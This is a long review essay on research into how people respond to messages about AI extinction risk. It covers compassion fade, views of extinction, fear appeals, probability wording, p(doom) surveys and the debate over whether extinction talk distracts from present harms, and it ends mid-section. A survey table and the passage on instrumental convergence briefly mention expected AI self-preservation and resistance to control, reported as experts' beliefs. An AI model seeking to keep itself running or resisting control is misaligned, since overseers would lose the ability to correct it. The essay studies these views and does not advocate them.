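The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll separately argue that compassion weakens as the number of victims rises. They call this compassion fade and think it may start with the second victim. In one experiment from *Compassion Fade* (2014), which they wrote with colleagues, people gave an average of 24.5 Swedish kronor when they saw one needy child and 21.5 when they saw two. They also reported weaker feelings for two. The experiment had 168 participants, and the difference in gifts is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that people might give more for two children than for one.

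*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, supports compassion fade on average, but results vary widely between studies. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two experiments in which the number of victims did not significantly affect people's feelings or their willingness to donate, volunteer or support a policy. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, although the number of children explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

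Another team showed 1,835 Americans either one sick child or eight and asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a $500,000 treatment. The average was about $3 in every group. This is weaker evidence against compassion fade than it looks, because many people offered the full $5 and could not have offered more for eight children.

These studies disagree about whether compassion falls as the number of victims grows, but none shows it rising nearly as fast as that number. People who give the same $3 for one child and for eight treat seven additional lives as if they made no difference, even though their compassion has not fallen. The evidence for this insensitivity is better than the evidence for a fall in compassion, and it creates a problem for anyone who argues from expected value. A speaker who replaces "8 billion deaths" with "10 trillion lost lives" multiplies the loss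 by 1,250, but the audience may not feel any difference.

Experiments that compare one child with eight can't show how people respond to 8 billion victims. The victims in these experiments were also always other people, whereas a listener who hears about extinction would be a victim herself. Some audiences may also respond to numbers better than others. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that compassion for victims in the natural world faded only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. By analogy, large numbers could affect people who already worry about AI and have little effect on everyone else, but this is an untested guess.

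Noetel and colleagues tested whether stories about AI raise more concern when they describe a single victim. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics. Every story raised concern. The versions about individuals raised it by only about 0.06 of a point more on the rating scale, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for how vivid people found the story.

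A victim's identity therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it made the story vivid. Writers could presumably make a story vivid in other ways, such as describing the morning when the cash machines stop working. But the researchers did not randomly assign vividness, and people may have rated the story as more vivid because they were already becoming worried. The most compelling version described an imaginary person killed by an AI-designed nerve agent, so a victim doesn't have to be real. That is encouraging for anyone describing an unprecedented danger, but a nerve agent attack is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

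### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than between the first and second, because only the third destroys the whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked the public in Britain and the United States a version of this question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In their version, the smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people, and humanity could recover. They counted respondents as finding extinction uniquely bad if those respondents saw a greater difference between 80 per cent and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying.

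Most people thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but few thought it uniquely bad. More of them did so when the researchers changed the question. These are the approximate results for one American sample, in which each person saw one version:

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophes sterilise people without killing them | 47% |
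| Catastrophes kill people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Catastrophes kill people, and humanity will have a very long and much better future if it survives | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked about human extinction mostly think about the immediate deaths. It is easier to think about the species when the scenario is zebras going extinct, or humans going extinct through sterilisation, because nobody is picturing dying people. Reminding people about the future has a similar effect.

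It would be unfair to call the answers to the first version a mistake. A catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people today would kill 6.4 billion, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only people alive now should find the difference between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent one four times as great as the difference between that and extinction. The majority's answer fits the way of counting that Shulman and Thornley recommend to governments, whereas Parfit's answer requires a view about people who don't exist yet.

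This research applies to AI better than the charity studies do, because it concerns extinction directly and participants in every version had to imagine an unprecedented event. When a speaker uses "extinction" to mean the loss of the whole future, many listeners are likely to think of a very large number of deaths. If she wants them to consider the future, she has to mention it. The last row of the table suggests that she will be most persuasive if she also makes that future sound worth having, and less persuasive if she says that AI will either kill everyone or leave the survivors miserable.

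However, the catastrophes in the experiment did not leave behind intelligent machines, which some people might see as a partial continuation of humanity. Participants judged how bad extinction would be, so their answers don't show how likely they think it is or whether they would give up anything to prevent it.

### Anger at the calculation itself

Even a careful calculation about survival can offend people. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, described a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needed a new liver. In one version, the alternative was to save another boy. In the other, it was to spend the $1 million for Johnny's transplant on the hospital's other needs.

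Tetlock calls the choice between two boys a tragic trade-off, because each option involves something people hold sacred. Participants thought better of the administrator if he found this decision difficult and took a long time over it. Choosing between a boy and money is a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against something ordinary. Participants thought worse of the administrator the longer he deliberated over this choice, even if he saved Johnny in the end, because they disapproved of him considering the money at all.

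People who put numbers on extinction risk may get a similar reaction. On Jones's figures, some people should accept a 33 per cent chance of death in exchange for faster growth. A listener may be so angry at the question that she doesn't consider the reasoning. A more cautious answer might not calm her, just as saving Johnny did not redeem the administrator.

People can see the same decision differently if its benefit is also saving lives. In Jones's other scenario, AI halves death rates from disease, so some people's survival is weighed against other people's. That makes it much more like the choice between the two boys. Tetlock found a comparable shift when he asked about a market in human organs. Some opponents relented if they could be sure that it would save lives and would not harm the poor. Executives who defend rapid AI development by talking about cancer cures instead of profits may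 benefit from the same shift, intentionally or not.

This finding probably transfers fairly well, because how people judge a decision-maker doesn't depend on whether the danger has a precedent. But Johnny was one identifiable boy, whereas governments routinely put a price on small changes in the risk of death for millions of strangers, and most people hardly notice. An extinction calculation resembles both cases, because it involves small changes in probability but includes the listener's own children. Anger at the calculation also doesn't prove that it is wrong, since that depends on the philosophical arguments about common measures.

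### Fear, with and without something to do

Research supports offering a remedy in a frightening message, but gives less support to the belief, held by many advocates, that the message will backfire without one. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants, mostly from studies of health messages. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

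Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they told people that they could do something effective about the danger, and 0.21 when they did not. Messages without a remedy still worked, but only about half as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear made things worse and found none. They found that fear worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits people have to keep up.

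These results weaken one explanation of why extinction messages seem to mobilise few people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists mortality avoidance, the tendency to turn away from thoughts of one's own death, among the barriers to such messages. Health warnings often mention death too, and they work on average. People may avoid the thought of everyone dying more strongly than the thought of lung cancer, but that would need separate evidence.

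A remedy for an AI catastrophe is harder to find. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet can lower his own risk by quitting, but a woman who reads about an AI takeover will barely change hers by writing to her representative. Her letter works only if many other people write too and the government then does something useful. An advocate can honestly say that the action is simple and needs doing only once, which should help, but she can't promise that it will keep the reader safe, as a doctor almost can with a vaccine.

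Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also global and no individual can stop it. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy account of the damage that climate change will do. Afterwards, people said whether they believed in climate change, supported various climate policies and would share a post about climate change on social media. They could also get a charity to plant real trees by doing a dull task, picking certain numbers out of a screen full of them.

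The gloomy message increased sharing by about 12 per cent, more than any other message. But people who read it did less of the task and so planted fewer trees than the control group. The message may have made the effort seem pointless, or some people may have been tired or short of time after a longer survey. None of the eleven approaches increased tree planting.

An AI campaigner who measures success by shares could therefore be choosing messages that discourage anything more demanding. This is probably the most useful warning in the general research, because AI campaigners also spread their messages online and want people to do things that take effort. The specific result is less certain to apply to AI. Most participants had already heard gloomy accounts of climate change many times, while an account of how AI could end humanity may be new to them, and looking for numbers on a screen is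 quite different from phoning a legislator.

Another approach is to make the danger feel closer. In the climate study, an exercise that did this strengthened belief the most, but only by 2.3 per cent. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a more elaborate method, in which people wrote with an AI program about how a long-term risk might affect their own lives. In two experiments, each on a different risk, this made the danger feel closer than a short account by an expert did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes was less reliable. A personal story may make an unprecedented danger feel real without changing what someone thinks should happen.

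### "Unlikely", 5 per cent, and "1 to 10 per cent"

Speakers who want to avoid false precision often describe a risk in words, but listeners don't agree on what the words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

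The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines the probability terms in its reports. "Very unlikely" means below 10 per cent, and "very likely" means above 90 per cent. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. Readers tended to understand the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Putting the number next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

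If the same happens with AI, a scientist who thinks the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and calls it "very unlikely" will leave some listeners thinking it is much higher, while one who thinks it is 95 per cent and calls it "very likely" will leave some thinking it is lower. Harris and Corner (2011) also found that people give the same word a higher probability if the outcome is more severe. Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so listeners could take "very unlikely" to mean an even higher probability.

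The wording of a probability can also affect what people decide. Teigen and Brun (1999) told people about a patient with migraine who was considering a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help her, but only about a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", though both phrases suggest a similar, fairly low probability. The first phrase directs attention to the treatment working and the second to its failing. "There is some possibility that AI will kill us" and "it is quite doubtful that AI will kill us" could likewise express the same estimate but encourage opposite policies. Unlike most results here, this one doesn't depend on the danger being familiar, because it concerns how the phrases direct attention.

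A speaker could instead give a range. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) presented figures such as the unemployment rate with or without a range around them. The range lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, although many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. A vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered trust more than the range did.

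Those ranges were fairly narrow and came from surveys and other measurements. A range for AI catastrophe comes from experts' judgement and can be enormous. A range of 3.9 to 4.3 per cent suggests careful measurement, but readers may take a range of 1 to 60 per cent to mean that the experts have little idea of the risk, and they may be roughly right. The experiments support giving ranges when uncertainty is modest, but they provide little evidence about how trust changes when a range covers most of the scale.

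### What a p(doom) leaves out

In the AI debate, people often give a single number, their p(doom), rather than a word or a range. A single number is quick to give and easy to compare, and it commits the speaker to something more definite than "serious possibility". But two people can give the same number for different reasons and then respond differently to the same news.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build AI that surpasses the best human scientists this century, and a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Ben is sure that someone will build it, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it would cause one. Both have a p(doom) of 10 per cent. If a company then builds such an AI, Ana's figure rises to 50 per cent and Ben's stays the same. A journalist who reported only that both had said 10 per cent would leave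 out their disagreement about how likely such an AI is to be built and how dangerous it would be.

Experts do disagree in this way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. He did not ask for their p(doom) but for the beliefs behind it:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
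| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better at science than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals or drives of its own | 37% |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AI of this kind | 27% |

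The answers formed two loose clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that others exaggerate the dangers. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Someone could have a low p(doom) because they believe such AI is centuries away, or because they believe it will arrive soon and follow instructions. New evidence about how fast AI is improving should matter a lot to someone who holds the first belief and much less to someone who holds the second.

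The survey also shows that dividing experts into two camps by a single number can be misleading. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks the probability is 2 per cent may find that alarming and still think a colleague who says 50 per cent is exaggerating.

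Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and gain resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. Respondents who knew more about the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about why it might be dangerous.

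This survey is a weak basis for generalising. About nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Judging by their average scores, there were only about seven safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that also supported Field's own work.

A p(doom) can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate among people at a Harvard book talk rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent after the talk and a discussion of both sides. People who already knew more about the subject moved less. Field also had experts read one of four texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear change in their views. The two results are compatible if people who have thought about the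 subject for years have more settled opinions. But people who chose to attend a talk on AI risk were probably open to persuasion, and a survey taken straight afterwards can't show whether the increase lasted.

The Harvard question also asked about the risk if people develop advanced AI "unimpeded". Suppose someone in the audience answers 70 per cent, but sees only a one in five chance that development will go ahead unimpeded. If she thinks the risk is otherwise negligible, her overall p(doom) is 14 per cent. Either figure could appear in a headline as her estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity. The 70 per cent figure could make her sound as if she had given up hope, even though she believes that governments will probably step in and succeed.

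## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of the extinction frame think that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms in newspapers, parliaments and foundations. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. For example, a front-page story about a 70 per cent chance of doom takes up space that an editor could have given to a man whom police arrested because a facial recognition program misidentified him. Experiments so far have found little sign of this effect in readers, but they provide much less evidence about editors, legislators and funders.

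### What the critics say

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction drew objections within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, points out that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asks whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. It argues that if the industry leaders who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once.

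About a month later, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, a phrase the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints are that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, and that it lets a small group of technology executives and engineers dominate the debate about regulation.

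In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist, accuse company laboratories of misdirecting regulators by publishing pseudoscience about imaginary scenarios. The present harms they list are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and software that helps employers underpay their workers. As an example of misdirection, they cite a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which AI executives voluntarily promised President Biden to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender read that phrase as a hint at the apocalypse. In January 2026, Bender remained more concerned about immediate risks, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*.

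*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, suggests how attention to one danger could reduce attention to another. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders can support only some of that work. If a government makes preventing extinction one of its highest priorities, it has to give other problems lower priority. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same problem.

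It is plausible that talk of extinction draws attention away from other subjects, but it's unclear whether those would be present harms such as privacy violations and biased hiring, or subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Richards and colleagues themselves mention climate change, pandemics and migration. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) add other threats, such as drug-resistant infections, and AI's possible benefits. Talk of extinction could also bring attention to present harms, since a legislator who first hears about AI because of it may go on to read about biased hiring.

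### Four things that talk of extinction could displace

The critics are making several predictions at once, and each needs its own evidence.

| What might suffer | How it could happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The public's concern | Readers come to see biased decisions as minor next to extinction | People who have read about extinction rate or rank present harms lower |
| Press coverage | Editors fill the space for AI stories with catastrophe | Fewer stories about present harms than would otherwise have appeared |
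| Policymakers' time | Committees hold hearings on future systems | Bills about present harms that stall for lack of time |
| Money | Funders move grants to research on catastrophe | Groups working on present harms lose money they would otherwise have had |

One of these predictions can be true while the others are false. Most of the critics worry at least as much about regulators and funders as about ordinary readers, so evidence about ordinary readers can't refute the whole hypothesis, although it is by far the easiest to collect.

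The word "distraction" also implies that the shift in attention is a mistake. Sailors who stop painting the deck to deal with a leak are not necessarily distracted. Critics therefore have to show both that attention moves and that extinction deserves less of it. Richards and colleagues argue for the second point on the grounds that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, and that a fully automated economy, which could do without people, is a long way off. Someone who finds that unconvincing could accept that attention has moved and be glad of it.

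### Do AI companies benefit?

Many critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. The *Nature* editorial claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence. If people can control the AI, the company keeps its profits, and if they can't, profits won't matter because everyone will be dead. Meanwhile, the company can appear responsible by funding safety research and avoid questions about the products it sells today. Jecker and colleagues make the milder claim that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics, even if they are sincere.

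The conflict of interest is real, but the argument from Loi and colleagues overlooks how companies could lose money. A government that believed in the danger might forbid a company to train its next model, and the company would lose money long before anyone found out whether superintelligence was possible. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues fear that belief in extinction risk could lead governments to control AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons research. The editorial warned of the opposite, that the extinction frame would weaken regulation. Both could be right if governments were strict about future systems and lax about present products, but companies would then lose as well as gain.

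Swoboda and colleagues question whether the existential-risk frame caused the benefits to AI companies. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed the public at the same time. They also note that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries by playing down the dangers. An AI company that exaggerated the danger of its products to escape regulation would be taking an unusual gamble.

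These doubts are reasonable, though Swoboda and colleagues have not measured what investors thought either. A fund manager who reads that a technology could overpower humanity might well conclude that it is worth investing in. To find out, someone would have to ask fund managers, or show them different descriptions of the same company.

Looking at who makes each argument doesn't help much in judging it, because people on both sides have a financial interest. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg was an executive at Meta when he said that current problems with AI deserved full attention. On the other side, Risto Uuk, a co-author of the reply by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk from AI. Company executives also signed the extinction statement.

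### What happened when people read the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first prediction, about the public's concern, with the headline experiments described earlier. They ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with another 4,800 Americans. The relevant comparison is between the people who read five extinction headlines and the control group, who read none.

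People then rated various outcomes. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance they gave of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The adjusted values account for the large number of hypotheses tested.

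| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
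| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As one would expect, the headlines strengthened readers' beliefs about catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. That is a modest change, but it came from five headlines.

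All but one of the changes for present harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction talk distracted people. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly significant after adjustment. Reading about one danger from AI may make AI seem more dangerous in general. The later results are too weak to establish that, so the experiments don't show that extinction talk draws attention to present harms either.

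The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction tended to rate present harms as more likely than other people did, but as less serious if they happened. Critics of extinction talk could have predicted the lower seriousness ratings, because a biased loan decision looks small next to the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but the evidence is almost as strong as it would be at 0.049. If Study 2 were the only experiment, it would tentatively support the distraction hypothesis.

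Study 3 was larger, and Hoes and Gilardi ran it partly to see whether the earlier results would hold. The fall in perceived impact did not appear again. Based on the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That range includes a small fall, but not one of 0.42. The simplest explanation is that the result in Study 2 was at least partly due to chance, though the studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each person there rated one randomly chosen statement from each category, while people in Study 3 rated them all. A story about extinction might make a single harm look smaller than it would make a whole list of harms look.

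The article's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but its text reports only no consistent evidence that they do. This does not show that there is no effect, since a small study can miss a large one. To show that an effect is absent, researchers have to decide what size of change would be too small to matter, and then rule out anything bigger. Study 3 comes fairly close, because its results make it improbable that ratings of either the likelihood or the impact of present harms fell by much more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If a fall of 0.2 points is trivial, this is decent evidence against distraction, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

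Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release on the study, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about the present. This goes a little beyond the ratings, in which people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally. Someone can think a burglary more likely than a house fire and still worry more about the fire. The equal impact ratings are odd, because few people would say that job losses are as bad as human extinction. Perhaps a scale from 1 to 10 is too narrow to show the difference, or perhaps people imagined something milder than extinction.

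### What the headlines couldn't test

For people in the extinction group, reading about extinction did not take the place of a story about present harms. In a newspaper, however, an extinction story may run instead of one about a biased hiring program, so readers never learn about the program. That would be the kind of distraction critics describe, and it could happen even if extinction stories never changed anyone's existing views about bias.

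The participants also read the headlines only once, after extinction had been in the news for months. If the 2023 coverage had already made people take present harms less seriously, it would have affected the control group too. Comparing the groups would not reveal that effect, and five more headlines might have added little to it.

Unlike rankings, ratings also don't force people to put one danger below another. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings, so its results don't show whether the extinction headlines would have led people to rank present harms lower.

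The experiment also provides little evidence about professionals. Editors choose stories partly by what competitors are running, and foundation officers divide a fixed budget, but a volunteer answering a questionnaire at home faces neither constraint. Hoes says in the press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the evidence supports little more than that.

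### What the press covers

If extinction had taken over the news about AI, it should be easy to find there. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, looked for it in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4o, pick out and classify the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, these shares mentioned each kind:

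| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About seven articles mentioned a societal risk for every one that mentioned an existential risk, though an article could count in more than one category. The share of articles mentioning existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent) and environmental risks much less often (0.7 per cent against 2.4 per cent). That difference probably reflects politics more than competition between the two subjects.

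The figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. When they checked the model against 1,060 harms that people had classified by hand, it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could hardly turn 7 per cent into a majority, though. A more serious limitation is that the count gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a passing mention on page thirty, so extinction could get the biggest headlines even if it rarely appears in the news.

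A companion study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers six countries over the same period with a different list of risks. Social, economic and environmental risks were again the most common, but in right-leaning American outlets the leading subject was people who misuse AI. For those readers, stories about criminals and foreign enemies may draw more attention away from bias than stories about extinction do.

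Both studies combine almost three years of coverage into one figure, so neither can show whether present harms received less attention when talk of extinction increased in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. It sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words describe and finds that warnings made up a much larger share afterwards. Words for a risky situation, which need not specify what is in danger, increased more than words for something at risk. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant.

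This finding suggests that vague alarm may be replacing discussion of both extinction and bias, rather than extinction replacing bias. Neither side talks about this possibility much. A reader who learns only that experts are worried about "AI risks" doesn't know whether they mean biased mortgage decisions or human extinction. We can't tell from this finding how much specific reporting was lost, if any.

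Displacement is hard to measure over time because the total amount of AI coverage has grown so much. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI's dangers in one month, 5 about extinction and 95 about present harms. In a month a year later they publish 400, 60 about extinction and 340 about present harms. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 95 to 85 per cent, but their number has more than tripled. Critics of extinction talk could cite the share and defenders the number, but to know its effect they would need to estimate how many stories about present harms would have appeared without it. If 400 would have appeared, talk of extinction displaced 60. If only 300 would have appeared, it added 40, perhaps because editors responded to it by hiring someone to cover AI.

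A researcher could get closer to an answer by tracking individual newspapers week by week around the extinction statement of May 2023, to see whether those that gave it the most space then published fewer stories about present harms than expected from their earlier coverage. This test would still be imperfect, because a newspaper with an editor keen on technology will cover both subjects heavily.

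Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while existential risk became more prominent, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money. This makes a collapse in interest unlikely. But interest in AI of every kind was rising after ChatGPT's release, so searches about bias might have grown even faster if extinction had not been in the news.

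### Can people worry about both?

The simplest reply to the critics is that people can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, call it absurd to assume otherwise. Both men have helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They also treat some present harms as risk factors, such as addictive apps that damage people's mental health and leave them less able to deal with other threats. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also want people to discuss both present harms and doomsday.

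One person can worry about two things at once, and the experiments fit this, but it doesn't answer Richards and colleagues, whose argument is about institutions. A parliamentary committee can care about two bills and have time to debate only one. Price, who wrote *Big bang, low bar* alone a year later, concedes that time and money are limited. He thinks this is a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, so that specialists don't waste effort.

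Price's main argument is about the burden of proof. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Since some leading scientists think the actual risk is far higher, he considers it reckless for a journal as influential as *Nature* to dismiss their concerns as fearmongering.

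Price makes a good case against dismissing the risk, but he doesn't show how much attention it should get. A low bar for taking a danger seriously might justify a research programme and some new rules without making AI as high a global priority as nuclear war. Richards and colleagues, who also want some of this research to continue, compare AI with asteroids. An asteroid could kill everyone, yet governments spend little on preventing an impact because it is so unlikely. Price would presumably accept that reasoning if he thought an AI catastrophe was equally unlikely. The two sides are closer on the principle than they appear, and much of their disagreement about distraction is about how likely a catastrophe is.

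Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into four claimed effects: talk of existential risk increases investment, gives executives control of the debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would harm work on present problems. They find most of the links unsupported. For example, Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which a company would not do if it could shift everyone's attention to the future.

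They are right that the critics have supplied little evidence, but their own counter-evidence is mostly single cases like this one. They also leave finite attention, the mechanism Richards and colleagues rely on, out of the premises in their version of the argument. They respond to it only briefly, saying that attention is not always zero-sum (one subject's gain need not be another's loss) and that concern about existential risk may spread to other risks.

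Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this stops working when people count enormous numbers of future lives, as in the calculation that ranked Grant B above Grant A, because no present harm can then outweigh them.

But few people reason like this. In the surveys described earlier, most people didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The objection matters mainly for a few wealthy funders. Loi and colleagues report that one of them, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure doesn't show that campaigns against present harms would otherwise have received the money, which would have to be checked against grant and budget records.

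Remedies for present harms and extinction risk can also conflict even when there is enough attention and money for both. Richards and colleagues give the example of a law that stops companies from releasing their models for anyone to download, which might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands but could also make AI less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction argument, acknowledge a similar problem. A regulator concerned with present harms may want developers to remove biased and abusive material from their training data, while one who fears an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent it.

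## Which descriptions of AI risk move people to act?

Several organisations tested different messages about AI risk between October 2025 and August 2026, and extinction came last in both of the tests that compared it directly with a range of other harms. Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger might still win more support for a law by talking about jobs or children. But campaigners who want new laws on AI need people to sign petitions, ring their representatives and turn up at meetings, and the tests are much better evidence of which messages people find persuasive than of what people do afterwards.

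### Choosing the best and the worst

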